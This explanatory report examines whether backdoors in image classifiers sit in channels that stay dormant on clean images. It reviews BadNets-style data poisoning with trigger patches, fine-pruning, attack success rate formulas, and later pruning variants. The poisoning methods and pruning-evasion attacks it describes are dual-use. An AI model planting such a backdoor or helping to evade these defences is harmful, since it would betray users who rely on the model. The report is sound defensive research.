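# Pruning dormant channels as evidence about where backdoors sit in convolutional networks

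## What are backdoors, channels and dormant neurons?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a neural network during training. The network classifies ordinary inputs correctly and goes wrong only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In image classifiers the trigger is often a patch, a small local mark such as a sticker, though some attackers blend a faint pattern into the whole picture. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts backdoors as poisoning attacks, its term for attacks at the training stage, and traces the first one to 2017.

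One way to remove a backdoor is to find the parts of the network that produce it and cut them out. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, removed the parts of one layer that stay mostly inactive while the network processes ordinary inputs, and this often disabled the backdoor. The result looked like evidence that backdoors sit in a few parts that the network doesn't need for its normal work. This combines a claim about how many parts are involved with a claim about which parts they are, and the evidence is better for one than for the other. We need to define some terms to state both claims exactly.

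### A sticker on a stop sign

The standard example comes from *BadNets* by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). Their network found traffic signs in pictures from a car-mounted camera and classified them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. To plant a backdoor, they copied training images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, and changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit". The data set recorded each sign's location, so they could place the square and scale it to the sign automatically.

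Then they trained the network in the usual way. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine the network's output, to shrink the gap between its outputs and the labels. With the doctored images in the training set, the gap is smallest when the network outputs "stop" for a plain stop sign and "speed limit" for a stop sign with a yellow square, so training creates the backdoor without anyone setting the weights by hand.

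The backdoor worked on 90.3% of stop signs with the square. On clean images, those without a trigger, the network averaged 89.3% accuracy across the three kinds of sign, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the photo a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A customer who receives a trained network normally tests it on a validation set, a collection of labelled images that weren't used in training, and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. None of those images has a yellow square on the sign, so the test never activates the backdoor. The backdoor also has little effect on overall accuracy on clean images. With a flower sticker as the trigger, clean accuracy was 90.2%, slightly higher than the honest network's. Accuracy sometimes dropped more within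 a single class. In the yellow-square network, it fell from 88.3% to 82.9% on clean speed-limit signs, but a customer with no honest network for comparison has no reason to find 82.9% odd.

Gu and colleagues point out that the customer usually specifies the architecture, so the attacker can't simply add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first. The backdoor has to fit into the same layers that do the normal work, which raises the question of where in those layers it sits.

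### Filters, channels and the classifier

A convolutional layer takes in a stack of grids of numbers and outputs another stack. A colour photograph enters the network as three grids, for red, green and blue. The layer contains a set of filters, each a small block of weights. A filter slides across the input, and at every position the layer multiplies the filter's weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. These sums form a new grid, called the filter's output map or channel. A layer with 256 filters therefore has 256 output channels, and each filter takes in all the channels of the layer before.

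A textbook chapter, *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, works through an example with two 3×3 input grids and a filter made of two 2×2 blocks. At the first position, the products add up to 19 on one grid and 37 on the other, so the first output value is 56. The whole output map is 56, 72, 104 and 120. Applying a second filter with slightly larger weights to the same input gives a second map of 76, 100, 148 and 172.

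The layer then usually adds a constant, the filter's bias, to every number in the map and applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit) function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The resulting numbers are the channel's activations. If the first filter above had a bias of −100, its map would become −44, −28, 4 and 20, and its activations would be 0, 0, 4 and 20. With a bias of −130, all four numbers would be negative before ReLU, so all four activations would be zero.

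Liu and colleagues call a neuron "active" if its output is above zero and "dormant" if its output is zero. A channel has one output per position, and these outputs change from image to image, so the practical measure is the channel's mean clean activation, which is its output averaged over all positions and a set of clean inputs. From here on, a dormant channel is one whose mean clean activation is zero or close to it.

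ReLU outputs are never negative, so an average of exactly zero means that the channel output zero at every position on every clean image. An average close to zero is harder to interpret. A channel that outputs 10 at one of 36 positions on one image in a hundred, and zero everywhere else, has a mean of about 0.003, but it could still determine how the network classifies that image.

Strictly, a neuron in a convolutional layer is one number in the output map, produced by one filter at one position, and all the neurons in a channel share a filter. Many papers on pruning, however, write "neuron" when they mean the whole channel. Liu and colleagues explain in a footnote that "pruning a neuron" means reducing the layer's output channels by one. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, count only 4,810 neurons in ResNet-18, a common image classifier with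 11 million weights, which is one for each filter plus one for each of the ten classes. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, use the two words interchangeably. This report uses "channel" throughout.

The output of the last convolutional layer goes to the part of the network that does the classification. In the traffic-sign network of Gu and colleagues, that layer has 256 channels. For each region of the picture that might contain a sign, a pooling step reduces every channel to a 6×6 grid, giving 256 × 36 = 9,216 numbers. These enter two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each, where every unit computes a weighted sum of all the numbers from the layer before. A final layer turns the result into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's output.

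So all the information the classifier receives, including any sign of the trigger, comes through those 256 channels. A channel that is zero everywhere on an image adds zero to every weighted sum, so removing it leaves the network's answer for that image unchanged. This is why removing dormant channels from a network does little harm to its accuracy, whether or not it has a backdoor.

### Two measures of a backdoored network

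Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that it misclassifies in the way the attacker wants.

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance, as with the stop signs that become speed-limit signs. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that get that answer. The count should exclude images that already belong to the target class, as it does in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025). Otherwise, an accurate network with no backdoor would score about 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. A network with a low attack success rate may still put triggered images in another wrong class, so *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) separately reports the share of triggered images classified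 correctly.

In an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do, and there is no target class to count. For this case Liu and colleagues define the rate from two accuracies:

attack success rate = 1 − (accuracy on triggered inputs ÷ accuracy on clean inputs)

Gu and colleagues backdoored one of their traffic-sign networks by giving each training image with a yellow square a randomly chosen wrong label. The network reached 86.4% accuracy on clean images and 1.3% on triggered ones, so the attack success rate is 1 − 1.3/86.4, or about 98.5%. Dividing by the clean accuracy corrects for mistakes the network makes without the trigger.

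The formula can give an attack success rate above zero even for a network that nobody attacked. The honest network in the same experiment had 90.0% accuracy on clean signs and 82.0% on signs with the square, presumably because the square covers part of the sign. That drop gives an attack success rate of about 9%. An untargeted rate somewhat above zero after a repair is therefore weaker evidence of a surviving backdoor than the same rate from a targeted attack.

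### Who does the pruning

A user prunes a network that someone else has trained. In the setting of Liu and colleagues, the user cannot afford to train a large network and sends the training data and the architecture to an outside company, which returns the weights. The company is the attacker, and it may add as many poisoned images as it likes, change the training procedure or even set weights by hand, but it must keep the architecture and never sees the user's validation set.

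Wu and Wang consider a user who has downloaded a network and knows nothing about its training data. In their main comparison of defences, this user has only 500 clean images. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, describes access to some clean data as a standard assumption in the field. Nearly 60% of the defences it reviews start from an already trained network, as pruning does.

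The user does not have the trigger and may not know whether there is a backdoor at all. Someone who had the trigger could run the same images through the network with and without the trigger and see which channels respond. Zheng and colleagues compute this difference to study backdoors, and note that defenders generally cannot use it. A user can measure clean accuracy and mean clean activation but not the attack success rate, so they cannot see when pruning stops the backdoor from working. Published attack success rates come from researchers who have the trigger, usually because they planted the backdoor themselves.

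A user in this position has to choose which channels to remove based on how they behave on clean inputs. One way is to remove the least active channels first, but this helps only if the backdoor depends on those channels.

### Concentration and separation

A carrier is a channel that contributes to the misclassification when the trigger is present. The concentration claim is that a backdoor has few carriers. The separation claim is that the network does not use these carriers to classify clean inputs.

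Concentration depends on how many channels carry a backdoor, and separation depends on whether those carriers overlap with the channels active on clean images. A backdoor can have either property without the other. Suppose the last layer has 256 channels, of which 100 are active on clean images and 156 are dormant. A backdoor with five carriers, all among the active channels, is concentrated but not separate, and removing every dormant channel would leave it intact. A backdoor with 120 carriers, all among the dormant channels, is separate but not concentrated by any reasonable standard. Removing the dormant channels would destroy it completely, and a user who saw only that result could easily conclude that it had few carriers.

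Neither claim can be settled just from how these networks work. On concentration, *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* warns against assuming that each channel detects its own feature. Training adjusts the channels to be useful jointly, so a combination of several channels' outputs may detect an edge. The same could be true of a trigger such as a yellow square. Gu and colleagues did find channels that seemed to respond only to the trigger, but they observed this in particular networks.

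A single channel can contribute to both clean and backdoor behaviour. Liu and colleagues note that because ReLU outputs have no upper limit, a backdoor could depend on how strongly a channel responds, with moderate outputs serving clean inputs and very large ones signalling the trigger. They then built an attack that deliberately puts clean and backdoor behaviour into the same channels.

Separation may also fail without any such effort from the attacker. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes a backdoor in spiking networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses. The attacker plants it by altering training examples while leaving their labels correct. Pruning the quietest units until clean accuracy had dropped by four percentage points left the attack success rate unchanged in three of the test settings. The largest drop in the others was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard error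 of 0.27. The paper attributes this to the network learning the trigger with the same units that clean examples already use, which left no dormant unit to remove. That fits the result, but failed pruning is indirect evidence of overlap and doesn't show how many units the backdoor used.

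## Why did researchers suspect that idle channels hold the backdoor?

The suspicion dates from the first backdoor experiments. Gu and colleagues backdoored traffic-sign networks and a small classifier of handwritten digits, then searched both kinds of network for the parts that had learned the trigger. They found candidates in both, but in different layers.

### Where the trigger showed up

The digit classifier had two convolutional layers, with 16 filters in the first and 32 in the second. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. The attack the researchers analysed aimed to make the network label each triggered digit as the next digit up, so that a 3 with the bright pixel would be read as a 4. The trained network gave the attacker's label to all but 0.56% of triggered digits.

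The digit images are greyscale, so each first-layer filter is a single 5×5 block of weights and can be drawn as a small image. Gu and colleagues found filters that looked dedicated to recognising the trigger. They inferred that the deeper layers would encode the trigger sparsely, an early form of the concentration claim. They then looked for confirmation in the traffic-sign networks and reported nothing about the digit network's deeper layers.

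A picture of a filter shows what the filter matches, but not how it responds to clean images. The corner is always dark in clean digits, so nothing there resembles the trigger, but the filter slides over the whole image and may also respond to the digit's bright strokes.

The traffic-sign networks had no such filters in their first layer. Gu and colleagues partly attributed this to the variety of the photographs. The trigger in the digit images always has the same size and position, so one small filter can match it. Traffic signs and the triggers on them appear at many scales and angles. Early layers in networks for real photographs tend to detect edges and patches of colour, which later layers combine into larger shapes. The network might detect the trigger in the same way.

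The researchers didn't test this explanation, and the part about angles fits poorly with how they made the images. They had no data on each sign's angle, so they couldn't rotate the pasted trigger to match. Differences in scale alone might be enough.

The trigger was easier to find in the last convolutional layer, which has 256 channels. Gu and colleagues took the untargeted network, averaged the layer's activations over clean images and over triggered images, and subtracted one average from the other. Three groups of channels stood out. According to the paper, these channels are active "if and only if the backdoor is present", and the trigger doesn't affect the others. The paper doesn't give the number of channels in the three groups, so the result is only weak evidence that the backdoor is concentrated in a few channels.

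The statement about the other channels may also be too strong. In the 2019 journal version by Gu and colleagues, the colour scale for the difference between the two averages appears to run from about −20 to 40, which suggests that some channels became less active when the trigger appeared.

These backdoors also have to do more than detect the trigger. The digit network has to recognise the digit to turn a 3 into a 4 and a 7 into an 8. The untargeted traffic-sign network also has to recognise the sign's true class to avoid it. If it chose at random among three equally common classes, it would be right about a third of the time, but it was right on only 1.3% of triggered signs. Channels that identify ordinary digits and signs therefore probably contribute to the wrong answers too, so in these two attacks separation can hold at most for the channels that signal the trigger.

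### Amplifying the suspected channels

The activation maps showed a correlation between the trigger and certain channels. Gu and colleagues also changed those channels in an experiment on transfer learning, which reuses a network trained for one task as the basis for another.

In this experiment, a user downloads the backdoored US network to classify Swedish traffic signs, keeps its convolutional layers, and retrains all three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. The resulting network had 74.9% accuracy on clean signs and 61.6% on triggered ones. A Swedish network built the same way from a clean US network had 72.7% accuracy on clean signs and 70.2% on triggered ones, so the trigger does little harm without the backdoor. Some of the backdoor's effect therefore survived the retraining. The channels that had responded to the trigger on US signs also responded to it on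 Swedish ones.

The researchers then multiplied the input weights of these channels by a factor k before handing the network to the user. They expected larger activations to cause more errors on triggered images and few on clean ones. The table shows five of the seven values of k they tried, with attack success rates calculated from the two accuracies using the untargeted formula.

| k | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on triggered signs | Attack success rate |
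|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% | 17.8% |
| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 30.3% |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 34.0% |
| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 45.0% |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 48.1% |

Between k = 1 and k = 100, accuracy on triggered signs halved, while clean accuracy fell by 15.5 percentage points. The researchers intervened on a chosen set of channels, and the network's answers changed, more so when the trigger was present. This shows that the outputs of these channels affect the classification, which the maps could not establish.

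The fall in clean accuracy is hard to reconcile with the idea that the channels are idle on clean images. Multiplying a channel's weights and bias by 100 leaves a negative pre-ReLU sum negative, so the activation stays at zero. A channel that was inactive on every clean sign would therefore stay inactive at any k, and the classifier would receive the same values for clean signs as before.

Gu and colleagues state in the journal version that they multiplied both the weights and the biases. In that case, some of the amplified channels must have already responded to clean Swedish signs, perhaps too weakly to stand out on a map. The 2017 version mentions only the weights. If they multiplied only those, the amplification itself could have activated silent channels. For example, a channel with a weighted sum of 20 and a bias of −100 outputs zero, but multiplying only its weights by 10 gives 200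 − 100 = 100. Variation from retraining could explain a small drop, but is unlikely to explain a fall at all six steps.

It is also unclear how much the experiment reveals about the original backdoor, because the Swedish network has a new classifier. Liu and colleagues point out that gradient descent, the usual training method, only updates the weights of neurons that at least one input activates. If a channel barely activates on clean Swedish signs, retraining hardly adjusts the weights that connect it to the classifier, and they stay close to their random starting values. A trigger that strongly activates such channels could scramble the class scores by sending large numbers through these nearly random weights, whatever the channels did in the US network.

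A comparison, such as amplifying an equal number of other channels, would have helped, but Gu and colleagues report none. Amplification also can't show whether the backdoor needs these channels. Testing that would require setting their output to zero in the original network and checking whether the trigger still works.

### From idle channels to spare capacity

At the end of the 2017 paper, Gu and colleagues wrote that they expected backdoors to be hard to detect, but thought it might be possible to find sections of a network that validation images never activate and inspect what those sections do. They did not propose removing the sections. The journal version drops the suggestion and cites the pruning work of Liu and colleagues as an existing defence.

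Two of the three researchers on that pruning work, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, had also written the 2017 paper. Before pruning anything, Liu and colleagues repeated the activation comparison on two other backdoored networks. One recognised faces, and its trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses. It identified anyone wearing them as a person the attacker had chosen. The other recognised spoken digits, and it output the next digit up when a certain noise pattern was added to the recording.

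They report that in both networks, the trigger activates channels that are dormant on clean inputs. They published a map only for the face network, showing the average activations of its last convolutional layer on clean and triggered images. They describe the "backdoor neurons" as "clearly visible" in the triggered map. This extended the observation to a different architecture and a targeted attack, though again without a count of the channels involved.

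Liu and colleagues combined these maps with an argument about capacity. A backdoored network performs its normal task about as well as a network without a backdoor, but it has also learned to respond to the trigger. It must therefore have had what they call spare learning capacity, beyond what the normal task required. The maps show channels that stay idle on clean inputs but activate on the trigger. Liu and colleagues concluded that the attack had used these idle channels for the backdoor, and that removing them might disable it.

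*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) later formalised the inference from a working backdoor to spare capacity. It defines memorization capacity as, roughly, the number of extra sets of inputs, irrelevant to the clean data, that a classifier can memorise while still classifying the clean data correctly. In the paper's setting, a successful backdoor attack exists if and only if this number is above zero for the inputs that the attacker's triggers can produce. If the number is at least k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once, each with a different trigger.

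But memorization capacity is a property of the data and of the family of classifiers that training can choose from. The theorems don't show which channels hold the extra rule, and a network can have spare capacity without idle channels. A layer whose channels are all active on clean images might still encode the trigger in an unusual combination of their outputs. The attack that Liu and colleagues later built to evade pruning depends on this kind of capacity. The evidence for suspecting idle channels therefore comes from the activation maps.

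### What an averaged map leaves out

*UNIT* (2024) addresses a possible objection to the maps, that a bright sticker might activate certain channels in any network, backdoored or not. It compares activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In a network without a backdoor, the two distributions were indistinguishable, while in backdoored networks the activations were much higher on triggered images. The response therefore comes from the backdoor training. However, the comparison covers only channels already selected as backdoor neurons, so it gives little information about the rest of the layer.

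*Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) maps all 128 channels of a final convolutional layer and also finds some that clearly respond to the trigger. It is therefore reasonable to accept that backdoored networks often have such channels. It is harder to establish whether these channels cause the misclassification.

Researchers often treat the two as the same thing. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) takes the difference that Zheng and colleagues compute and uses it as an "oracle metric" for how much each channel contributes to the backdoor:

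trigger-activated change = average of (activation with trigger − activation without trigger)

But the formula contains only the channel's own activation. The channel's effect on the classification also depends on the weights that later layers apply to that activation.

Suppose a single weighted sum follows the last convolutional layer. The trigger raises channel A by 10 and channel B by 2, and their weights towards the attacker's class are 0.1 and 3. Channel A is five times as bright as channel B on the map, but it adds only 1 to that class's score, while channel B adds 6. In the networks above, several fully connected layers follow the last convolutional layer, so the effect of one channel can also depend on the other channels' activations.

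Averaging can hide a channel's response to the trigger. If the trigger raises a channel's activation by 10 on half the images and lowers it by 10 on the other half, the average change is zero. Liu and colleagues note that a backdoor might also work by suppressing channels that clean inputs activate. A search for channels that are idle on clean images would miss both kinds of channel.

Research on ordinary networks gives a further reason for caution. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether units that respond selectively to one class are important to the network. They measured selectivity as

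selectivity = (highest class average − average over the other classes) ÷ (sum of the two)

which is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. If clean and triggered images counted as two classes, a channel that was active only on triggered images would score 1. They then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's error grew.

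In a fully connected network for handwritten digits, selectivity and importance were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.095, and many highly selective units had hardly any effect when removed. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective channels tended to matter less.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) objects that overall performance is the wrong measure for selective units, because removing one may barely change average accuracy yet still damage accuracy on a particular class. The paper finds that selectivity predicts a unit's importance to a class reasonably well. This lends some support to the activation maps, since a backdoor is also a narrow behaviour that average accuracy barely reflects. Neither paper studied backdoored networks, but both measured a unit's importance by removing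 it, a test not yet applied to the maps of 2017 and 2018.

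## How does dormant-channel pruning work?

Liu and colleagues tested whether dormant channels hold the backdoor by removing them. Their procedure needs only the network and some labelled clean images. The user measures how active each channel is on those images, then removes channels one at a time, starting with the least active. The user checks clean accuracy after each removal and stops when it has fallen by more than a preset amount.

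### Ranking the channels

The user runs N clean validation images through the network and records the activations of one layer. If each channel in that layer has H rows and W columns of positions, the mean clean activation of channel c is

m(c) = (1 / NHW) × Σₙ Σᵢ Σⱼ aₙ(c, i, j)

where aₙ(c, i, j) is the activation of channel c on image n at row i and column j. For example, a channel with activations of 0, 0, 4 and 20 on one image and four zeros on a second has a mean of 24/8 = 3.

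The user sorts the channels by this number, smallest first. One sort is enough because channels in the same layer don't feed into each other, so removing one doesn't change the activations of the rest. The user then removes the channels one at a time in that order and measures clean accuracy after each removal. This takes no training, and a layer with 256 channels needs at most 256 measurements.

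Liu and colleagues stopped pruning once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. That limit reflects how much accuracy the user is willing to lose, not any property of the backdoor.

### What removing a channel does to the next layer

Removing a channel deletes its filter and the weights that the next layer applies to its output, and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. In the speech network of Liu and colleagues, each filter in the last convolutional layer has a 3×3 block of weights for each of its 384 input channels, or 3,456 weights in total. In the traffic-sign network of Gu and colleagues, removing a channel from the last convolutional layer also deletes 36 × 4,096 = 147,456 weights in the classifier.

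Setting a channel's output to zero has the same effect as removing it. To fit networks onto very small chips, *Differentiable Network Pruning for Microcontrollers* (2021) multiplies each channel by 0 or 1. The weights that compute or use a zeroed channel can then be safely deleted.

Setting only the filter's weights to zero may not be enough. *Domino Saliency Metrics* (2022) points out that the channel's output can still be nonzero because of a bias or batch normalisation, a step in many newer networks that rescales and shifts each channel. For example, a filter with zero weights and a bias of 5 outputs 5 at every position on every image. The trigger can no longer influence that channel, but the constant still enters every sum in the next layer and may lower clean accuracy, which would end the pruning early.

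If the next layer is also convolutional, each of its filters loses one input grid. In the earlier textbook example, losing the second grid would cut the first output value from 56 to 19. Pruning an early layer therefore changes the activations in all later layers, and a ranking of those layers based on the intact network may no longer be right.

Liu and colleagues avoided this complication by pruning only the last convolutional layer, which they took to be the third in the face network and the fifth in the other two. They gave a different reason for this choice, arguing that later layers encode features sparsely, so removing a channel there has a larger effect on the network's behaviour. But sparse encoding means only a few channels represent any one feature, so they were already assuming something close to the concentration claim. They report no tests on other layers, and a backdoor with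 few carriers in the last layer could still have many in earlier ones.

### Three phases of pruning

Liu and colleagues describe pruning in roughly three phases. The user first removes channels that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, which changes neither clean accuracy nor the attack success rate. The user then removes channels that the trigger activates but clean inputs don't, so the attack success rate falls while clean accuracy holds. Finally, the user starts removing channels that clean inputs activate, and stops pruning when clean accuracy begins to fall.

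The table shows an invented layer with ten channels, in a network that sorts images into ten classes. In each row, the last two columns give the results after removing that row's channel and every channel above it. The intact network has 95.0% clean accuracy and a 99% attack success rate.

| Channel | Mean clean activation | Mean activation with trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
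| 1 | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 99% |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 99% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 95.0% | 99% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 5.1 | 95.0% | 88% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 6.4 | 94.9% | 41% |
| 6 | 0.05 | 4.7 | 94.6% | 3% |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 92.1% | 3% |
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 84.0% | 4% |
| 9 | 2.3 | 2.2 | not removed | not removed |
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.9 | not removed | not removed |

Channels 1 to 3 do nothing on either clean or triggered images, so removing them has no effect. Channels 4 to 6 carry the backdoor. They barely respond to clean images, and the backdoor stops working once all three are gone. The network still assigns 3% of triggered images to the attacker's class, but these are ordinary mistakes. Removing channel 7 brings the total loss of clean accuracy to 2.9 points, within a limit of 4. Removing channel 8 brings it to 11 points, so the user puts that channel back and leaves the other seven out.

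Pruning can remove carriers before unused channels, because the ranking uses only clean activations. In this example, channels 3 and 4 differ by just 0.01. If channel 4 had been silent on every clean image, it would have tied with channels 1 and 2 and might have been removed first. Liu and colleagues found that early pruning had no effect on the backdoor. The carriers may have responded faintly to clean images and so ranked a little higher than the unused channels, or pruning may have removed some carriers in that stage without noticeably lowering the attack success rate.

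The point at which clean accuracy starts to fall is also an imperfect guide to which channels are dormant. Liu and colleagues note that earlier researchers, who pruned networks to reduce the computation they needed, could remove a significant fraction of neurons without losing accuracy. Some of those neurons may have been active but redundant. If two channels respond to the same edge, the network may do just as well with one of them. If a channel that carries the backdoor is also redundantly active on clean images, it could be pruned before clean accuracy dropped, and the backdoor would wrongly appear to be separate from the channels that process clean images. To rule this out, researchers would need to report the removed channels' mean activation on clean images as well as the network's accuracy.

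### Why the user can't tell when the backdoor has gone

The user has the numbers in the table's clean columns but not those in the trigger columns. In the example, the sixth removal stops the backdoor from working and lowers clean accuracy from 94.9% to 94.6%, a change that doesn't stand out. A cautious user who stopped one channel earlier would be left with a backdoor that still worked 41% of the time.

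Now suppose another network has the same clean activations and the same clean accuracy after each removal, but its backdoor works by pushing channels 8 and 9 far above their normal levels. The first seven removals leave its attack success rate at 99%. The user sees the same numbers as before, so they stop at the same point and end up with a working backdoor.

The user's best option is to prune as far as the accuracy limit allows. If the separation claim is true, the dormant channels, including all the carriers, should be gone by the time clean accuracy falls noticeably. This would hold for any number of carriers, so the rule's success is not direct evidence that the backdoor is concentrated in a few channels.

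### How later researchers changed the test

Researchers still use this test to show that a new attack survives pruning or that a new defence does better, but they often change the procedure. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor that stays inactive in a published network until someone fine-tunes the network for a new task. They removed the least active 20% of channels from each convolutional layer in the last two stages, and did not use clean accuracy to decide when to stop.

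In a fine-tuned ResNet-50 that classified remote-sensing images, this reduced the attack success rate from 87% to 20%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 93% to 62%. Under a 4% limit, pruning would have stopped much earlier, at an attack success rate the paper doesn't give. In the ten-channel example, however, a fixed 20% is too little. It removes only channels 1 and 2 and leaves the backdoor untouched, although the user could have removed five more. In the first three attacks, too, the backdoor survived until well over half of the layer had been pruned.

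Jin and colleagues also ranked channels by mean absolute activation, which ignores minus signs. This makes no difference after ReLU but can matter before it. With a bias of −130, the textbook filter from earlier gives −74, −58, −26 and −10 before ReLU. ReLU turns all four into zeros, so the channel is dormant, but their mean absolute value before ReLU is 42. A ranking by that value might keep this channel and remove others that clean images activate. The paper's description doesn't specify whether they measured activations before or after ReLU.

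Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, also limited the loss in performance but applied the limit differently. They tried pruning ratios from 10% to 95% and chose the largest one that kept performance within 2.5% of its original level. This can remove more than stopping the first time the limit is exceeded. If performance falls by 3% at a ratio of 40% but by only 2% at 50%, the original procedure stops before 40%, while this one goes on to 50%. They also pruned a different kind of network, the adapter that passes image features to a language model, and measured performance by the quality of the resulting captions and answers.

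Tests that limit the loss of clean accuracy use different limits. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) ends pruning after a drop of more than 5%, while *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) allows 2%. To stay within its limit on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, *Universal Backdoor Attacks* reduced its pruning ratio to 10%. The same paper found that when a defender fine-tunes a backdoored network, the backdoor weakens roughly linearly as the defender gives up more clean accuracy. An attack that survives a 2% limit might therefore fail under a 5% one.

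Some researchers choose the amount of pruning with information that no real user has. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) calls fine-pruning sensitive to its settings and searches pruning ratios from 20% to 90% for the best result against each of six attacks. Choosing the best result presumably involves looking at the attack success rate. In the ten-channel example, such a search could stop at channel 6. The search shows what pruning could achieve with perfect information, which is useful for studying where a backdoor sits but is weak evidence of how well a user would do.

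Using triggered inputs to choose how many components to prune can make a large difference. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) tested several pruning methods on backdoors in LoRA adapters, small sets of weights added to an existing model. One method removed the components most sensitive to the trigger. When the researchers fixed the number in advance at one, the attack success rate was 28.7%. When they used triggered inputs to choose the number, they removed two components and the rate fell to zero.

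Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, found a similar effect with Wu and Wang's pruning method, which ranks channels by their sensitivity to small changes instead of by their activity. When Xu and colleagues pruned as much as they could without losing more than two points of clean accuracy, the average attack success rate was still 51%, and the backdoor was gone in only 3 of 14 networks. When they removed a fixed 20% of channels instead, the backdoor was gone in 5 of 8 networks, but 2 of the 8 no longer worked. According to Xu and colleagues, the code for this method in Wu and colleagues' benchmark picks the pruning threshold that gives the lowest attack success rate on the test set.

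The choice of layers also matters. Xu and colleagues pruned 30% of channels from the same backdoored networks, either in the last convolutional layer alone or in all the larger convolutional layers, then briefly fine-tuned the networks on clean data. They tested three networks from each of two training recipes that differed in length.

| Length of original training | Layers pruned | Clean accuracy lost | Attack success rate afterwards |
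|---|---|---|---|
| 100 passes through the data | Last only | 1.5 points | 2.0% |
| 100 passes through the data | All larger layers | 7.1 points | 1.6% |
| 40 passes through the data | Last only | 2.0 points | 11.9% |
| 40 passes through the data | All larger layers | 7.9 points | 2.0% |

In the networks trained for longer, pruning more layers lowered accuracy by over five additional points with almost no benefit. In those trained for less time, it removed most of what was left of the backdoor. A report of only "30% pruning" could describe either row, and a 4-point limit on accuracy loss would have ruled out pruning all layers in both cases. Because these figures include fine-tuning, they don't show what pruning did by itself. The accuracy loss also depends on how much clean data is available. In networks without a backdoor, Xu and colleagues found that fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy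 by 3.8 points when the user had 1% of the training data and by 0.3 points when the user had all of it.

These differences remain even when researchers use the same software. Abad and colleagues ran each defence with the default settings in its official code, and most defences' results still varied widely between data sets. A default pruning ratio that removes only unused channels in one network may remove channels that another network needs for clean images.

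Reporting both curves over the full range of pruning makes results easier to compare, because readers can apply any limit they like. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this for object detectors, which are networks that locate and label objects, raising the pruning threshold from 10% to 90%. In three of the detectors, the attack success rate fell below 50% once the threshold passed 50%, 60% or 70%, but by then they had become much worse at their normal task. The paper concludes that the backdoor weakened because the whole detector was collapsing. Against attacks that make objects disappear, more pruning raised the attack success rate, presumably because a damaged detector misses objects with or without a trigger.

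## How many channels had to be pruned in the first three attacks?

In all three of their attacks, Liu and colleagues had to prune 68% to 82% of the channels in the last convolutional layer before the attack success rate dropped sharply. Clean accuracy was still close to its original level at that point. They kept pruning until clean accuracy had fallen by 4%. By then the face backdoor no longer worked at all, but the attack success rate was still 13% in the speech network and 35% in the traffic-sign network.

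These final figures are a poor basis for ranking the three backdoors, because the networks had different tasks, triggers and numbers of classes, and one of the three rates comes from a different formula.

### Sunglasses on faces

The face attack comes from Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. The attacker pastes a picture of the sunglasses onto photographs of various people and labels those photographs as the target person. The attacker doesn't know the network's architecture or the rest of the training data, and can add only a few images. In a data set of about 600,000 images, 57 doctored ones were enough for a success rate above 90%, even though Chen and colleagues counted a match only if the network's confidence was above 85%.

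Liu and colleagues repeated the attack on the same data set, YouTube Aligned Face, which contains video frames with the faces moved into a standard position. They used 100 images of each of 1,283 people, training on nine tenths of the images and testing on the other 12,830. The network was DeepID, a face recogniser whose three convolutional layers feed two parallel branches that join in the last two fully connected layers. They pruned the third convolutional layer because everything that reached either branch had to pass through it.

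To plant the backdoor, they picked 180 people at random, added the sunglasses to photographs of them and changed the labels on those photographs to the target person. The paper doesn't give the number of altered photographs per person, but even one each would make 180, about three times as many as the original attack needed. They must also have kept some correctly labelled photographs of these people, because the network reached 97.8% clean accuracy, and it could hardly have exceeded 86% without seeing any. The finished network identified every triggered test image as the target.

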